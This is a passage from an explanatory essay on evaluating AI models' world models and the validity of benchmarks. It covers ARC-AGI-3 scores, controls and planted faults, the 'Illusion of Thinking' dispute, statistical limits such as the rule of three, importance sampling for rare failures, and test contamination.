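In May 2026, the best models scored less than 1% on ARC-AGI-3. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize examined 160 recorded games and the models' reasoning to find out why. Most often, a model noticed what an action did but couldn't turn this into a rule for the whole game. Models also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout, and wasted actions on moves that would make sense only in those games.

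In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. Acting on that belief worked on the first level, but the second required pushing shapes into place, and the model kept clicking on targets and never recovered. The model would have seemed to understand the game if it had been judged only by its success on first levels.

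The scores then rose very quickly. The later figures in this table come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 7 October | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.82% |
| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 2.55% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
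| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

For the leading models, this gap has closed. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It kept notes on objects, positions and rules in a compact notation it had devised for each game. Smaller models released in the same months still score only a few per cent.

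Part of the increase came from how the models connect to the game. In ARC Prize's standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes from one turn to the next. Astra's best score was 62.7% in that setup and 99.9% in one that also preserved its hidden reasoning between turns. In July, OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and condense long histories. Some of the earlier failures may therefore have occurred because the models' reasoning was not kept between turns. But the models themselves also improved a great deal, since GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% in the same standard setup where Astra reached 62.7%.

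ARC Prize cautions that its games are deterministic and have fixed goals. Epoch AI tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on Earthborne Rangers, a longer game with cards and a rulebook, and let them play many times and take notes. It saw very little evidence that the models learned from playing, and all three stayed far below an expert's score of 20 points out of 21. These models are older than GPT-6, so the result may already be out of date.

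Newer models can also design good experiments. In AlienCode, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a single test whose output exposed two altered rules about positions in a list. Together, these rules affect 51 of the 70 tasks, and the model's accuracy rose from 11.0% to 81.9% in that round. When the researchers instead gave the systems the results of randomly generated experiments, the median final score was 5.7%.

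*ExplorationBench* concludes that systems learn more in AlienCode when they choose the experiments themselves. The median score was 67.4% when they chose, and 41.2% when they were given the same experiments and results. But the first figure uses each system's best run out of three, while the second uses a single run per system. Averaging the three runs instead lowers the first median to 43.0%. The experiments given to the systems came from the best runs, so choosing may still help, but the evidence is much weaker than the published comparison suggests.

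The variation between runs is itself a serious weakness. Under the same conditions, Kimi K3 finished one AlienCode run with 79.0% and another with 5.7%. Someone who tested the model only once could have concluded either that it can learn an unfamiliar language or that it can't.

### Simulations that run but describe a different game

A language model can predict what happens next in an environment directly, or it can write a program that makes the prediction. Li and colleagues point out that in the second case the program is the world model, and the language model only writes it. This makes the world model easy to inspect, because an evaluator can compare the program with a reference, rule by rule.

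In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (November 2026), Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues gave five language models descriptions of nine simple games. For each game, the models had to write a program specifying the players, the states, the available actions, the probability of each outcome and what each player can observe. Each model made three attempts per game, producing 135 programs.

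An automatic check found that 134 of them were valid, meaning that they ran and were internally consistent. All 135 passed a checklist of elements that the program should contain or avoid. The researchers then compared each program with their own version of the game. They matched up players, states and actions that had different names, and followed both versions for three moves. Coverage is the share of the reference's structure that the program reproduces, and precision is the share of the program's structure that the reference justifies. The overall match is

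F1 = 2 × coverage × precision / (coverage + precision).

As a simplified example, suppose the reference has 10 possible transitions and the program has those 10 plus 30 others. Coverage is 1, precision is 0.25 and the match is 0.4. The average match for the 134 valid programs was 0.366, and only 28 matched the reference exactly.

| Model | Coverage | Precision | Average match | Exact matches out of 27 | Average match by a second method |
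|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 8 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 9 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 6 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 4 | 0.71 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.52 |

Claude Opus 5 had the best score of the ten systems in AlienCode but the lowest match here, even though all 27 of its programs were valid. In a bidding game, it added bid amounts that the case explicitly ruled out, and one version of the game grew to 101 states. Even a perfect planner using that program could choose a strategy that doesn't exist in the real game.

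Some mismatches aren't mistakes, because the measure penalises a program for dividing a situation more finely than the reference does, even if both are right. When the researchers tried it on ten hand-written models, one scored only 0.68, which they put down to finer branching. The results also depend on the method. The last column of the table, which compares lists of features instead of matching the structures step by step, gives much higher scores and puts Qwen first. Claude Opus 5 comes last by both methods, so its tendency to add structure is probably real, but 0.366 shouldn't be read as the share of the rules that the models got right.

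Agreement also varied more between games than between models, from an average match of 0.10 on one game to 0.63 on another. When all five models differ from the reference on the same game, the description may allow several reasonable versions. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning, so the scores probably understate what GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 can do. They also didn't test whether plans made with the faulty programs would fail in the reference games, and that test would best measure how much the errors matter.

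The errors were different in less tightly defined situations, such as decisions about scarce resources, where four of the five models mostly left out things the researchers expected. Small changes in the description could also alter the program. In a case about an anonymous workplace complaint, Llama 3.3 wrote a two-step path from evidence to action when the setting was India, and a chain of 16 states when it was a Native American setting in the United States. Djaffal and colleagues produced only one program for each setting and haven't yet had people judge whether such differences are justified, so the differences are worth investigating but don't establish bias.

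These models had only a description to work from. In one ARC-AGI-3 setup, GPT-6 Astra could run code as well as play, and it wrote a simulation of a maze game with guards and moving patrols. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened in the game. Such a check can catch an invented rule, but only if the model reaches a situation where the rule affects what happens.

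## How do we know that the test itself is right?

A model can score low on a targeted evaluation even when its world model is right. The questions may have no right answer, the format may cause errors, or the model may represent the rules correctly but apply them incorrectly. Psychologists have the same problem when they measure things they can't observe directly, such as personality traits. They use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. Evaluators can check the construct validity of their test by running it on systems whose world models they already know.

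### Systems with a known result

| How the test could mislead | Check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Some questions have no right answer, or the scoring is faulty | A system that holds the true rules should pass | The true street map in the taxi tests by Vafa and colleagues; the oracle for orbits |
| Guessing earns a good score | An untrained or random system should fail | The untrained network in the taxi tests |
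| Occasional slips look like a wrong world model | A system with the right rules and random slips should give different results | The corrupted map of Manhattan |
| The model can't handle the format | The model should pass questions in the same format where the suspected rule is right | The HANS examples where word overlap works |
| Something other than the missing cases caused the failure | A model trained on equally reduced data should pass | The weather models that lost as many samples as noTC, but kept the strong storms |

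Some of these controls are more informative than others. The true street map scored 1.00 on every measure that uses only outputs, but the taxi tests grade answers against that same map, so its score mainly shows that the code works. The orbit oracle had to learn from examples, so its success shows that the examples were enough for a learner that knows the state.

Warrier and colleagues tried two such controls on AutumnBench, their set of 43 grid worlds, and both gave awkward results. One control, a program with direct access to the true rules of every world, scored well below people on all three types of task. In planning tasks, it searched at most 10 moves ahead. To detect a changed rule, it played the same random actions in the original and altered worlds and reported the first difference. That difference can be misleading in the 17 worlds that involve chance, although the researchers repeated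 the comparison 10,000 times to reduce the problem. A model could therefore have a perfect picture of a world's rules and still score low because it plans badly or draws poor inferences from its observations.

The other control was a program that acted at random. Within 1,000 steps, it reached the planning goal 39.9% of the time on average, while the five models from 2025 succeeded on between 14.0% and 34.9% of planning tasks. The models may have stopped sooner, so they weren't necessarily worse than random. But a planning score of 35% is very weak evidence that a model has learned anything about the rules. Success means much more in the 13 worlds where the random program never reached the goal than in the nine where it always did.

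### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In 2025, a missing control helped to start a public argument about whether language models can reason. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The researchers, who worked at Apple, used four puzzles that come in any size. Two of them became the focus of the dispute:

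- *Tower of Hanoi:* the solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- *River Crossing:* n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

Beyond a certain puzzle size, every reasoning model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. Close to that point, the models also began to write less reasoning as the puzzles grew, although most were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution method for Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop problem-solving abilities that generalise.

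Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the experiments were at fault. The most damaging objection was that some River Crossing puzzles had no solution. The boat held three people in every puzzle with four or more pairs, but six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that size. The scoring program had counted each unsolvable puzzle as a failure by the model.

Lawsen also pointed out that the models could write at most 64,000 tokens. At about 10 tokens per move, the 4,095 moves for 12 disks take about 41,000 tokens, which fits, but the answer for 13 disks takes about 82,000, which doesn't. When he instead asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models did very well, though he ran too few trials for reliable statistics. He also noticed that the instructions for a third puzzle, Blocks World, asked for the shortest solution, while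 the scoring accepted any valid solution, which is much easier to find.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They explained the second removal by saying that a larger boat would change the nature of the puzzle, which is a strange way to describe puzzles that had no solution. But they also made some good points in their defence:

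- The models mostly failed River Crossing from three pairs onwards, and that puzzle has an 11-move solution.
- With eight disks, the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255, long before the model could run out of space.
- One model, DeepSeek-R1, still failed at eight disks when it always chose its most likely token, so random sampling didn't cause the failure.

Lawsen had conceded that most models fail well before the limit. He suggested that they stop early because of wrong estimates of how much they can write. That could explain an unfinished answer but not a wrong move at step 40.

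Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both explanations on another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used only solvable River Crossing puzzles, and the model reliably solved even the one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It did worst with four and five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. The number of pairs was therefore a poor measure of difficulty. For Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and restated the position before each request. The model still started to fail at around eight disks, so the length of the answer can't be the whole explanation.

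Lawsen's request for a program doesn't settle the matter, because a model could reproduce one of the many Tower of Hanoi programs in textbooks and on websites without being able to follow it. Random slips at a constant rate don't fit the results either. If the first error typically comes at around move 40, the model should complete the 31 moves for five disks only about half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at that size. Its error rate per move must have risen with the number of disks.

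Some of the reported failures were artefacts of the test. The real failures show that reasoning models from early 2025 couldn't reliably carry out long sequences of exact moves, a much narrower claim than the original paper made. A program with the true rules would have identified the impossible puzzles before anyone tested a model. The six-pair puzzle has 12 people and a boat, each on one of two banks, so it has at most 2¹³ = 8,192 arrangements, which an ordinary computer can search in well under a second. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) avoided the problem by using only Tower of Hanoi, which always has a solution.

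### Planting a known fault

Controls can show that a test doesn't raise false alarms, but evaluators also want to know how many real faults it misses. They can't count the misses in an ordinary model because nobody has a complete list of its faults. They can, however, build models with faults they chose and count how often the test finds them.

Researchers did this in 2022 for programs that search for failing subgroups, such as the rare tumour types in the problem of hidden stratification. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, created 1,235 test settings from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each setting had a labelled data set, a model and at least one subgroup on which the model did worse. They planted three kinds of fault:

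- *Rare cases:* the subgroup made up only 1% to 10% of its class in the data.
- *Shortcuts:* the right answer was correlated with some other feature, so the model could learn to rely on that feature.
- *Wrong labels:* between 1% and 30% of the subgroup's labels were incorrect.

The researchers kept a trained model only if its accuracy was at least 10 percentage points lower on the subgroup than elsewhere. Their search method, also called Domino, places images and text in a shared numerical space, looks for clusters with many errors and describes each cluster in words. It found the planted subgroup in 36% of settings, compared with at most about 24% for earlier methods.

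Even the best method therefore missed nearly two-thirds of the faults. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model has a 50% chance of having one such fault, and runs a search that finds 36% of these faults and never raises a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls only to 0.32/(0.32 + 0.5), or about 39%.

A trained model may also have faults that nobody planted, and a search that found one would look as if it had failed. Eyuboglu and colleagues dealt with this by adding simulated models, whose errors outside the planted subgroup were random. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, instead tried to make the planted faults the only ones. They generated simple pictures of coloured shapes and trained networks to detect whether a picture contained a square. They gave the wrong label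 to every training picture with certain chosen combinations of features, such as a square together with a circle. They then confirmed that each network was wrong on nearly all pictures with its chosen combinations and right on about 99% of the others.

With a complete list of blindspots, the researchers could score a search in two ways. The discovery rate is the share of true blindspots that the search finds, and the false discovery rate is the share of its reported groups that don't belong to any blindspot. Suppose a network has three blindspots and a search reports ten groups, six of which lie within blindspots and together cover two of the three. The discovery rate is then 67% and the false discovery rate is 40%. Calculating the false discovery rate requires the full list, because a group that matches no known blindspot might match an unknown one.

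Plumb and colleagues also explain why a high error rate within a reported group proves little. If a model is right on 90% of photos of zebras with people, a search could group the other 10% together and make it look as if the model always fails on such photos. Evaluators should therefore test the model on new examples that fit the group's description.

In 100 experiments of this kind, the researchers' own method, PlaneSpot, often did better than existing methods. They also found similar patterns with 100,000 real photographs. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) later used the same kind of planted blindspots to compare a newer method with PlaneSpot.

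Planted faults are usually more clear-cut than natural ones. It is easier to find a blindspot where a network gets almost every picture wrong than a tumour type on which a medical model is only somewhat less accurate. A method's success rate on planted faults also applies only to the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant.

The same approach can expose a bad benchmark. Asadi and colleagues' text-only model had an obvious planted fault, because it couldn't see the X-rays. A sound test of image reading would have failed it, but the benchmark ranked it first.

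### Does a bad score predict failure elsewhere?

A test has predictive validity if its scores predict performance on something else that matters. The detour experiment checked this for the compression and distinction tests. The network trained on random walks had the best compression score and also handled detours best. But the experiment included only three networks, and two unrelated measures would rank three networks in the same order one time in six by chance. The random-walk network also scored best on the older linear probe. The experiment therefore supports the new tests but doesn't show that they predict trouble better than the probe does.

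A correlation estimated from only a few models is imprecise. If the scores of ten models on a targeted test have a correlation of 0.6 with their later performance, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true correlation runs from about −0.05 to 0.89. With 50 models, it runs from 0.39 to 0.75. The inductive bias probe had ten networks, and one erratic network distorted its results.

Warrier and colleagues compared AutumnBench with four other benchmarks. They added a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, to the original five, but some scores were missing.

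| Other benchmark | Models compared | Rank correlation with AutumnBench |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 6 | 0.89 |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 5 | 0.70 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 3 | 0.50 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 6 | 0.26 |

The researchers expected something like this, because fixing software involves learning how an unfamiliar system behaves and competition mathematics mostly doesn't. Psychologists look for the same pattern. A test has convergent validity if it correlates with tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity if it correlates less with tests of other abilities. Only about 1.7% of random orderings of six models would agree with the SWE-bench ranking this closely. But the researchers also calculated separate correlations for each type of task, 16 in all, so the highest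 ones are weaker evidence than they would be alone, and the researchers rightly advise caution about individual figures.

Larger models tend to do better at everything, so scores on two benchmarks can correlate strongly even if the benchmarks have nothing else in common. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applied a standard statistical method for extracting abilities from test scores to results from a public leaderboard. The method produced one dominant factor that appeared to represent model size. When Kearns accounted for size separately, the estimated abilities better predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the analysis.

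For example, suppose models' scores on a targeted test and their later performance each have a correlation of 0.9 with model size. If size were their only connection, we would still expect a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 between them. An observed correlation of 0.8 would therefore be no evidence that the test adds anything to knowing a model's size.

The same applies to held-out accuracy, since a targeted evaluation is worth running only if it reveals something that a held-out test doesn't. The best comparison would use many models of the same size with nearly the same held-out score, such as the 100 versions of BERT that D'Amour and colleagues trained with different random seeds. If the versions with the worst targeted scores also did worst on a new task, neither size nor held-out accuracy could explain the link.

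### Comparing models with people

One person solving a problem is enough to show that it is solvable, but comparing people's ability with a model's takes more care. For AutumnBench, Warrier and colleagues had 20 people attempt each problem and used the 80th percentile of their scores, rather than a typical score, as the human baseline. They chose this because online participants vary a lot in how hard they try, and they wanted to represent someone who is paying attention. Each model attempted each problem once and was scored on that attempt.

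This makes a large difference on problems that people either solve or fail. If five of the 20 people solve a problem, the 80th percentile is a perfect score. If everyone in the group has a 30% chance of solving each problem, at least five of 20 will succeed about 76% of the time. The "human" would then score at least 76%, while a model with the same ability would score about 30%.

The published scores are 90.2% for the human, 39.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 27.5% for o3, the best of the original five models. These figures exaggerate the difference between people and models by an unknown amount, though people may well be better at these tasks. A fairer comparison would give each model 20 attempts and apply the same percentile as for the human score, or use the average score for both people and models.

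Comparing people with models can also help show where an error comes from. The crowd workers' mistakes on HANS, unlike BERT's, didn't depend on whether the suspected shortcuts worked, and this difference is more informative than either total score.

### How often do benchmark designers check?

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) is the most thorough review of these practices. Twenty-nine experts examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

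| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark is meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Give evidence for construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compare results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compare results with people | 32.4% |
| Use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The standard for evidence was also fairly low, since it counted designers' own suggestions that their questions reflected what users want.

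Several of the review's recommendations would have helped in the cases above. Bean and colleagues advise designers to check the quality of every question, especially in large or automatically generated sets. Such a check would have caught the impossible river crossings. They also found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed require a structured answer format, which can be difficult for a model. They recommend testing separately whether the model can produce the format, and allowing retries.

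They also warn against reusing questions just because they are available. For example, the AIME is an exam that students take without calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

Neglecting statistics is the easiest problem to fix. Suppose two models each have a true accuracy of 70% and answer 100 questions. If their errors are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3/100), or about 6.5 percentage points. One model will beat the other by five points or more nearly half the time.

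## What can such tests not show?

A model that passes a targeted evaluation may still have other errors, and one that fails may rarely make the same mistake in use. Larger samples and better statistics solve part of this problem, but they don't help when nobody knows the right answer or when nobody thought to vary the condition that would expose an error.

### No failures in 3,000 tries

Suppose a model fails on a share p of cases, and an evaluator tests it on n cases drawn independently from one distribution. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. So after n random cases without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

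For n = 3,000, the limit is 0.1%. A service that answers a million questions a day could pass such a test and still be wrong nearly 1,000 times a day. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a car company that considers one accident worse than losing 100 million miles of faultless driving. To be 95% confident that its cars crash less than once per 100 million miles, the company would have to drive them 300 million miles without a crash.

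Like Hoeffding's inequality, the limit applies only to the distribution the cases were drawn from. If the kitchen model correctly answers 3,000 random questions about high altitudes, we learn nothing about its accuracy on pressure cookers. If the evaluator picked the questions by hand, the limit doesn't apply at all, because the questions weren't drawn at random from any distribution.

The cases must also be independent. Suppose a test has 30 sentence templates with 100 examples each, and a model always gets either all or none of a template's examples right. The 3,000 examples are then only 30 independent cases, so the limit is about 10% of templates instead of 0.1%.

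A language model can answer the same question differently each time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports that for some requests a harmful answer appears only after 10,000 or more attempts. One good answer to each question is therefore weak evidence about a model that will receive the same question many times.

### From a failure to a frequency

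A search for failures can't show how often a model fails in ordinary use. One illegal move proves that a chess model is unsound, but the illegal-move rule's 97% success rate applies only to games against an opponent using that rule. We can't infer from it how often the model would break the rules against ordinary players.

Importance sampling is a way to get back to a frequency. The evaluator draws cases from a distribution q that contains many likely failures, then gives each case a weight to correct for how often it occurs in real use. If p(x) is the probability of case x in real use and q(x) is its probability in the test, the estimated failure rate is

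(1/n) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over all the cases where the model failed.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 real cooking questions comes from a high altitude. An evaluator writes a test of 1,000 questions, half of them from high altitudes. The model gets 400 of the 500 high-altitude questions wrong and all the others right. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated failure rate is 400 × 0.002/1,000, or 0.08%. The standard error is about 0.003 percentage points. An ordinary random test would need about 830,000 questions to be as precise.

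The method underestimates the error rate if the model can fail on a case that can occur in real use but has no chance of appearing in the test. Suppose 2% of real questions involve pressure cookers, the model gets all of them wrong, and the test contains none. The estimate is still 0.08%, but the true rate is about 2.1%. The standard error doesn't reflect this gap, because it depends only on the cases in the test.

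A very small chance of appearing is enough in theory, but in practice it can be nearly as bad as no chance. Suppose the model also gets 1 in 2,000 low-altitude questions wrong, which raises its true failure rate to 0.13%. The 500 low-altitude questions in the test will miss this error 78% of the time, making the estimate too low. If one such failure appears, its weight of about 2 raises the estimate to 0.28%.

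The chess results can't be corrected in this way. The illegal-move rule always gives the same move in a given position, so most of the games people might play have no chance of appearing.

Uesato and colleagues showed that the method can find rare failures quickly when its conditions hold. They tested a simulated humanoid that was supposed to stay standing and fell about once in 110,000 runs. Random testing would have needed more than 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one fall, which is more runs than the humanoid's entire training. They instead trained a program to predict falls, using data from earlier versions of the humanoid that fell more often. They typically found a fall within 33 runs when they used this program to choose starting positions.

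The approach needed 15,000 runs instead of 510,000 to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three. It assumes that the finished system fails in similar ways to its weaker predecessors. If the predictor underrates some dangerous starting positions, the estimate will often be too low.

Researchers have since applied these ideas to language models. Angell and colleagues estimated how often a model gives harmful answers, matching brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) chose outputs that small models produce with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They checked their estimates of these probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. With only 65,536 runs of the model, importance sampling was the most accurate of the methods they tried.

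Importance sampling still has to find an input that causes the failure. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that for the rarest outputs it often finds none and returns an estimate of zero, which is easy to mistake for evidence that the model is safe. They also note that it needs the exact probability of each input. Wu and Hilton could calculate this because they had specified the distribution themselves, but nobody can do this for the questions people will ask a chatbot next year.

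Another approach divides a rare event into more common steps. A one-in-a-million failure might be the last of six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous step has happened. The evaluator estimates each chance separately and multiplies them. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a related idea. It samples only from the original model, but regularly shifts effort towards unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in the failure. This avoids designing a second distribution, though the evaluator still needs a way to identify those answers.

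### When nobody knows the right answer

These calculations all assume that the evaluator can recognise a failure. Many domains have no reference model, or only one that is less accurate than the model under test.

Looking at new cases without their answers is not enough to tell how accurate a model is on them. Suppose a model diagnoses a disease whenever a scan shows a certain shadow. In its training data, half the patients had the disease, and the shadow appeared in 90% of those with it and 30% of those without it, so the model was right 80% of the time. At a new hospital, 36% of scans show the shadow.

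Suppose a model diagnoses an illness whenever a scan shows a shadow, and shadows then become less common. One explanation is that a shadow means the same as before, so 75% of patients with one are ill, as are 12.5% of those without. The model's accuracy is then 83%. Another is that ill patients and healthy patients are each as likely to have a shadow as before, but only 10% of patients are ill, in which case its accuracy is 72%. The scans are identical under both explanations, so only actual diagnoses can tell them apart. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves more generally that nobody can estimate a model's accuracy from unlabelled cases without assumptions about how the data have changed.

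A disagreement between a model and its testers is hard to interpret if the model may have learned more than they know. The testers' expectation may be wrong, as it was for the glycine version of CDK2, or the model may have learned another accurate description, such as Kepler's ellipses for the simulated planets.

Three substitutes for a reference model remain, and each covers only part of what it did.

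Tests of *internal consistency* can be run without knowing the right answers. If a model gives contradictory answers to two versions of a question, at least one of them is wrong. If this happens for 10% of questions, the average error rate over the two versions must be at least 5%. But these tests can't set an upper limit on the error rate, because a model can be consistently wrong. The kitchen model, for example, is perfectly consistent when it gives 100 °C as water's boiling point at every altitude, but it is wrong at high altitudes.

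*Later measurement* works when the correct answer eventually becomes available. Tomorrow's weather will show whether today's forecast was right, and an experiment may one day show whether a predicted protein structure is correct. But the evaluator has to wait, and gets answers only for events that happen. A weather model's error on a hurricane stronger than any on record will stay hidden until such a hurricane arrives, which is too late to warn anyone about the error.

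Formal proof lets a weaker judge check a stronger model, because a program can verify every step of a proof that neither it nor its users could have found. This works only for questions that someone can state exactly, and a proof establishes only the statement proved. For example, a proof that a boiling point follows from an equation doesn't show that the equation describes real water.

### Too many conditions to test

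Even an evaluator who can mark every answer can't test a model under every change in conditions. If a situation has 30 features that can each take two values, there are 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, combinations. Testing them all at a million a day would take almost three years. Evaluators therefore have to infer how a model will do in conditions they haven't tested. Two theorems are too narrow to prove that such inferences are hopeless, though people often cite them as proof.

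The first is Gold's 1967 theorem, which Balogh and Jelasity cite to explain why they test only whether a chess model's moves are legal. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes its setting as a game. An opponent secretly picks a language (any set of sequences) from a known list and reveals its sequences one at a time, in any order, so that each one eventually appears. After each sequence, the learner guesses the language. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, every guess is right.

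For example, suppose the sequences are legal rides on an endless road running east and west. The rule might limit a taxi to one move in a row in the same direction, or two, or three, and so on, or there might be no limit. The opponent starts with rides that fit a limit of one. The learner must eventually guess "one", or it would fail if that were the rule. The opponent then adds rides with two moves in a row until the learner guesses "two", then rides with three, and so on forever, making sure every possible ride eventually appears. The learner sees exactly the rides that are legal when there is no limit, but never settles on that answer.

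The theorem rules out a learner that can identify every language in such a family from correct examples alone. One such family is the set of all languages that finite automata can describe. The theorem doesn't rule out learning any particular language, learning from a finite list of candidates, or producing only legal sequences. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that the last of these is possible for every countable list of infinite languages, although the learner may end up using only a narrow part of the language. For example, a taxi on the endless road that always alternates between east and west will never break the rule, whatever the rule is.

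Showing the learner examples marked as wrong also removes the obstacle. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains that the learner can keep guessing the infinite case until a counterexample appears. In the road example, it would guess "no limit" until someone showed it an illegal ride. If that ride had at most five moves in a row, the limit must be below five, which leaves four candidates.

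Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, apply this to testing. They prove that deciding whether a model ever produces false statements, given only examples of true ones, is possible exactly when identifying the language is possible. With correctly labelled examples of both, it is always possible for a countable list of languages. An evaluator with a reference model can label any case, so Gold's obstacle doesn't apply. But the proof guarantees only that the verdict will eventually be right, and the evaluator can't tell when that has happened.

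Software engineers have studied what a finite number of tests can guarantee. If a system has a finite number of states and the evaluator knows an upper limit on that number, a finite set of tests can prove that it matches its specification. According to *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022), the number of tests in one standard method grows in proportion to at most

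n² × kᵉ⁺¹,

where n is the number of states in the specification, k is the number of possible inputs, and e is the number of extra states the system might have.

The four-intersection street from the earlier example has n = 4 and k = 2. Ignoring the constant factor, a model with no extra states needs 32 tests. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) points out that each additional yes-or-no variable can double the number of states. If the model might store one such fact about the ride, it could have eight states and need 512 tests. With two facts, the number is about 131,000, and with three it is 8.6 billion. Neural networks can store far more than three facts, so passing a practical number of tests proves a match only if we assume the model is simple. In theory, there could even be faults that no feasible number of queries would reveal.

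The second theorem is called "no free lunch". *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates it with bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. This gives eight kinds of bowl, each either tasty or not. A learner has tried six kinds and must predict whether the other two are tasty. There are four possible combinations of answers. Any prediction is right about both kinds in one combination, about one kind in two, and about neither in one. If all four combinations are equally likely, every learner averages 50%.

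The theorem's conclusion depends entirely on that assumption, which means that the first six bowls carry no information about the last two, so nobody could learn anything. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that nothing justifies the assumption, and that a weaker result holds without it: any method that works from data alone will do badly in some situation where another method would do well. The theorem therefore rules out a method that is best everywhere, but one method can still be better than another in the world we live in. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) warns against confusing learning problems on which a learner does badly with unfamiliar cases on which a trained model does badly. The theorem is about the learning problems, so it is no evidence that any particular model will fail out of distribution.

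Extending a result to untested conditions always requires an assumption. If a model gives the right boiling point at 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 metres, it is probably right at 2,500 metres too, because boiling points change smoothly with pressure and so do most models' answers. There is much less reason to assume that a chatbot's answers change smoothly from one wording of a question to another. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewording can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

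### When the test becomes training data

Once researchers publish a test, its questions can enter the training data of later models, by accident or because developers want to fix the error. A model may then pass only because it has learned those cases. BERT's failures on withheld templates after retraining on HANS suggest that this can happen.

Uesato and colleagues found the same problem in one of the five humanoids they examined. When they tested it from the starting positions that had caused falls during training, none of them caused a fall any longer, but it still fell from other positions. Wu and Hilton note that training a model on the failures found by one search method generally gives weak protection against another method. New attacks also kept beating KataGo's defences.

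A high score on an old test doesn't necessarily come from memory. Gu and colleagues (2025) checked this by replacing answer options, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) by using newly written questions. Both found evidence for other explanations. But these checks cover only two kinds of test, and outsiders usually can't inspect the training data to find out whether memory explains high scores on the rest.

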